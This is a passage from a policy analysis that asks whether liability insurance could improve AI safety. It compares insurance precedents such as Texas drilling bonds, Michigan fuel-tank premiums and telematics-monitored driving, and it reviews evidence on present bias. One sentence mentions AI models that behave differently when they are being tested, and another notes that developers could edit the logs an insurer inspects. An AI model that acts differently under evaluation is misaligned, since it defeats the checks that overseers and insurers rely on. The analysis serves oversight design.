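States did not adopt compulsory insurance laws at random, and traffic, policing or car design may have changed at the same time. The estimate also assumes that these laws affect deaths only by increasing the number of insured drivers. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction matches what theory predicts when insurers cannot see how people drive.

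Another compulsory scheme, in Texas, had the opposite result. Insurers there could look at a driller's finances and safety record before offering a bond, and the driller remained responsible for the bill. Car insurers at that time knew a driver's age and past accidents but could not see how the person drove day to day, and they had no right to reclaim an ordinary payout. The effect of compulsory cover seems to depend on what the insurer can check and how much of the loss the policyholder bears.

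### How the cases compare with AI development

| Case | Could the insurer observe care? | How often losses occurred | Was cover compulsory? | When the reward came | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil and gas | Partly, from finances and safety record | Violations fairly rare, blowouts rarer | Yes | At licence renewal, when firms needed a bond to continue | Risky firms left and care probably improved |
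| Michigan fuel tanks | Mostly, from equipment | About 3 to 7 leaks per 100 sites a year | Yes | In each year's premium | Care improved and leaky sites closed |
| Workers' compensation | Mainly through past claims | Often at large employers | Yes, in nearly all US states | Over later years | Some prevention and some suppressed claims |
| Monitored driving | Yes, while the device was in the car | About one liability claim per driver in ten years | Insurance yes, monitoring no | Small discount at once, the rest at renewal | Safer driving, plus selection of safer drivers |
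| Flood experiments | Fully, by design | A 3 or 15 percent chance per round in the laboratory | Varied | In the same round in the laboratory | More spending on protection |
| Directors' and officers' insurance | Poorly | Lawsuits uncommon but expensive | No | Small price differences at renewal | No measured gain in safety |
| Compulsory car insurance | Poorly | Accidents common, deaths rare | Yes | After a claim, through a higher premium | More deaths |

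Of these cases, the Texas drillers' incentives most closely match those of an AI developer that could not pay for a catastrophe. The harm fell largely on others, and firms could avoid paying for it through bankruptcy. Small drillers reacted to the rule while large ones hardly did, probably because large ones already expected to pay for the damage they caused. The rule's effect therefore probably depended on whether a firm could pay for the damage, not on its size alone. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be like a large driller in an accident costing $200 million, but like a small one in an accident costing trillions.

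The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Insurers could pay for an abandoned well but not for a trillion-dollar disaster. Much of the benefit in Texas also came from moving production to larger firms, and a similar shift would not make AI safer if the largest developers also train the most dangerous models.

The Michigan study offers the best evidence for risk-based premiums, but the risk of a fuel tank leaking is easy to price. The tank's age is on record, engineers know why tanks leak, and a double-walled replacement almost eliminates the risk of corrosion. A few security measures for AI, such as limits on what an agent can access, may be comparable. But insurers have no similarly effective safeguard for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

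The way companies buy directors' and officers' insurance is the closest precedent for how an AI developer would buy liability insurance. The customer is a large company, its executives choose the insurer, and much of the risk depends on whether those executives listen to people who bring them bad news. If AI developers bought liability insurance voluntarily, this precedent should worry supporters of such insurance most.

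Monitored driving is a better guide to the smaller errors that AI agents make every day, which leave logs an insurer could inspect. But a developer controls its own logs and could edit them more easily than a driver could edit a monitoring device's records. Cyber insurance involves technology more like AI, and nuclear insurance involves possible losses closer in size to AI's, but no one has cleanly separated the insurers' effect on safety from the effects of other changes in either industry.

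### Whether any study isolates present bias

None of these studies isolates present bias. The laboratory experiment on floods comes closest, because Mol and colleagues measured participants' time preferences with 25 choices between €100 now and up to €185 in a year. More impatient participants did not spend less on flood protection. A loan that spread the cost of protection over ten rounds did not increase spending, even among the impatient.

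This is some evidence against the idea that loans and early discounts work by overcoming present bias, but the test was weak because the 12 rounds took minutes, so nobody had to wait long for the benefit of protection. Mol and colleagues also suggest that students may dislike borrowing, or may have disliked the 1 percent interest.

The measure labelled "present biased" came from questions about money that could not separate present bias from ordinary impatience. Suppose someone would give up €100 now only for at least €150 in a year. That person could have present bias (a β of two thirds) and no ordinary impatience, or ordinary impatience (a yearly δ of two thirds) and no present bias. To tell which, the researchers would also need to offer a choice between €100 in one year and a larger sum in two years. The present-biased person would wait for anything above €100, while the impatient one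 would still want at least €150.

Monitored drivers changed their behaviour although much of the reward came months later, at renewal. This suggests that they cared about future rewards, but the insurer also sent them text messages, and some devices beeped when they braked too hard. Jin and Vasserman could not separate the effect of the money from that of knowing they were being watched.

The fuel-tank records contain the most relevant evidence on delay. In Illinois, where keeping an old tank for another year cost its owner almost nothing, the number of active sites dropped abruptly in 1999, just after the federal deadline for upgrading tanks. In Michigan, where owners paid higher premiums every year for old tanks, they closed sites steadily between 1995 and 1999. The premiums seem to have led some owners to act years before the deadline. But an owner with no present bias would have done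 the same, since each year of delay meant another year of higher premiums.

Texas drillers were also especially likely to transfer leases close to their deadline, in the month when they had to renew their licence or the two months before it. Procrastination could explain this timing, but so could a sensible wish to keep a profitable well for as long as possible.

A cleaner test would vary only the timing of the reward. An insurer could pay a randomly chosen half of its customers as soon as an inspector verified a safeguard, and pay the others the same amount plus interest at renewal. Companies with easy access to credit should respond equally to both offers if nothing distorts their decisions. If the early payment worked better, insurers would know that timing matters, but they would still have to find out whether the reason was present bias, quarterly targets or managers who expected to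 leave before the renewal date.
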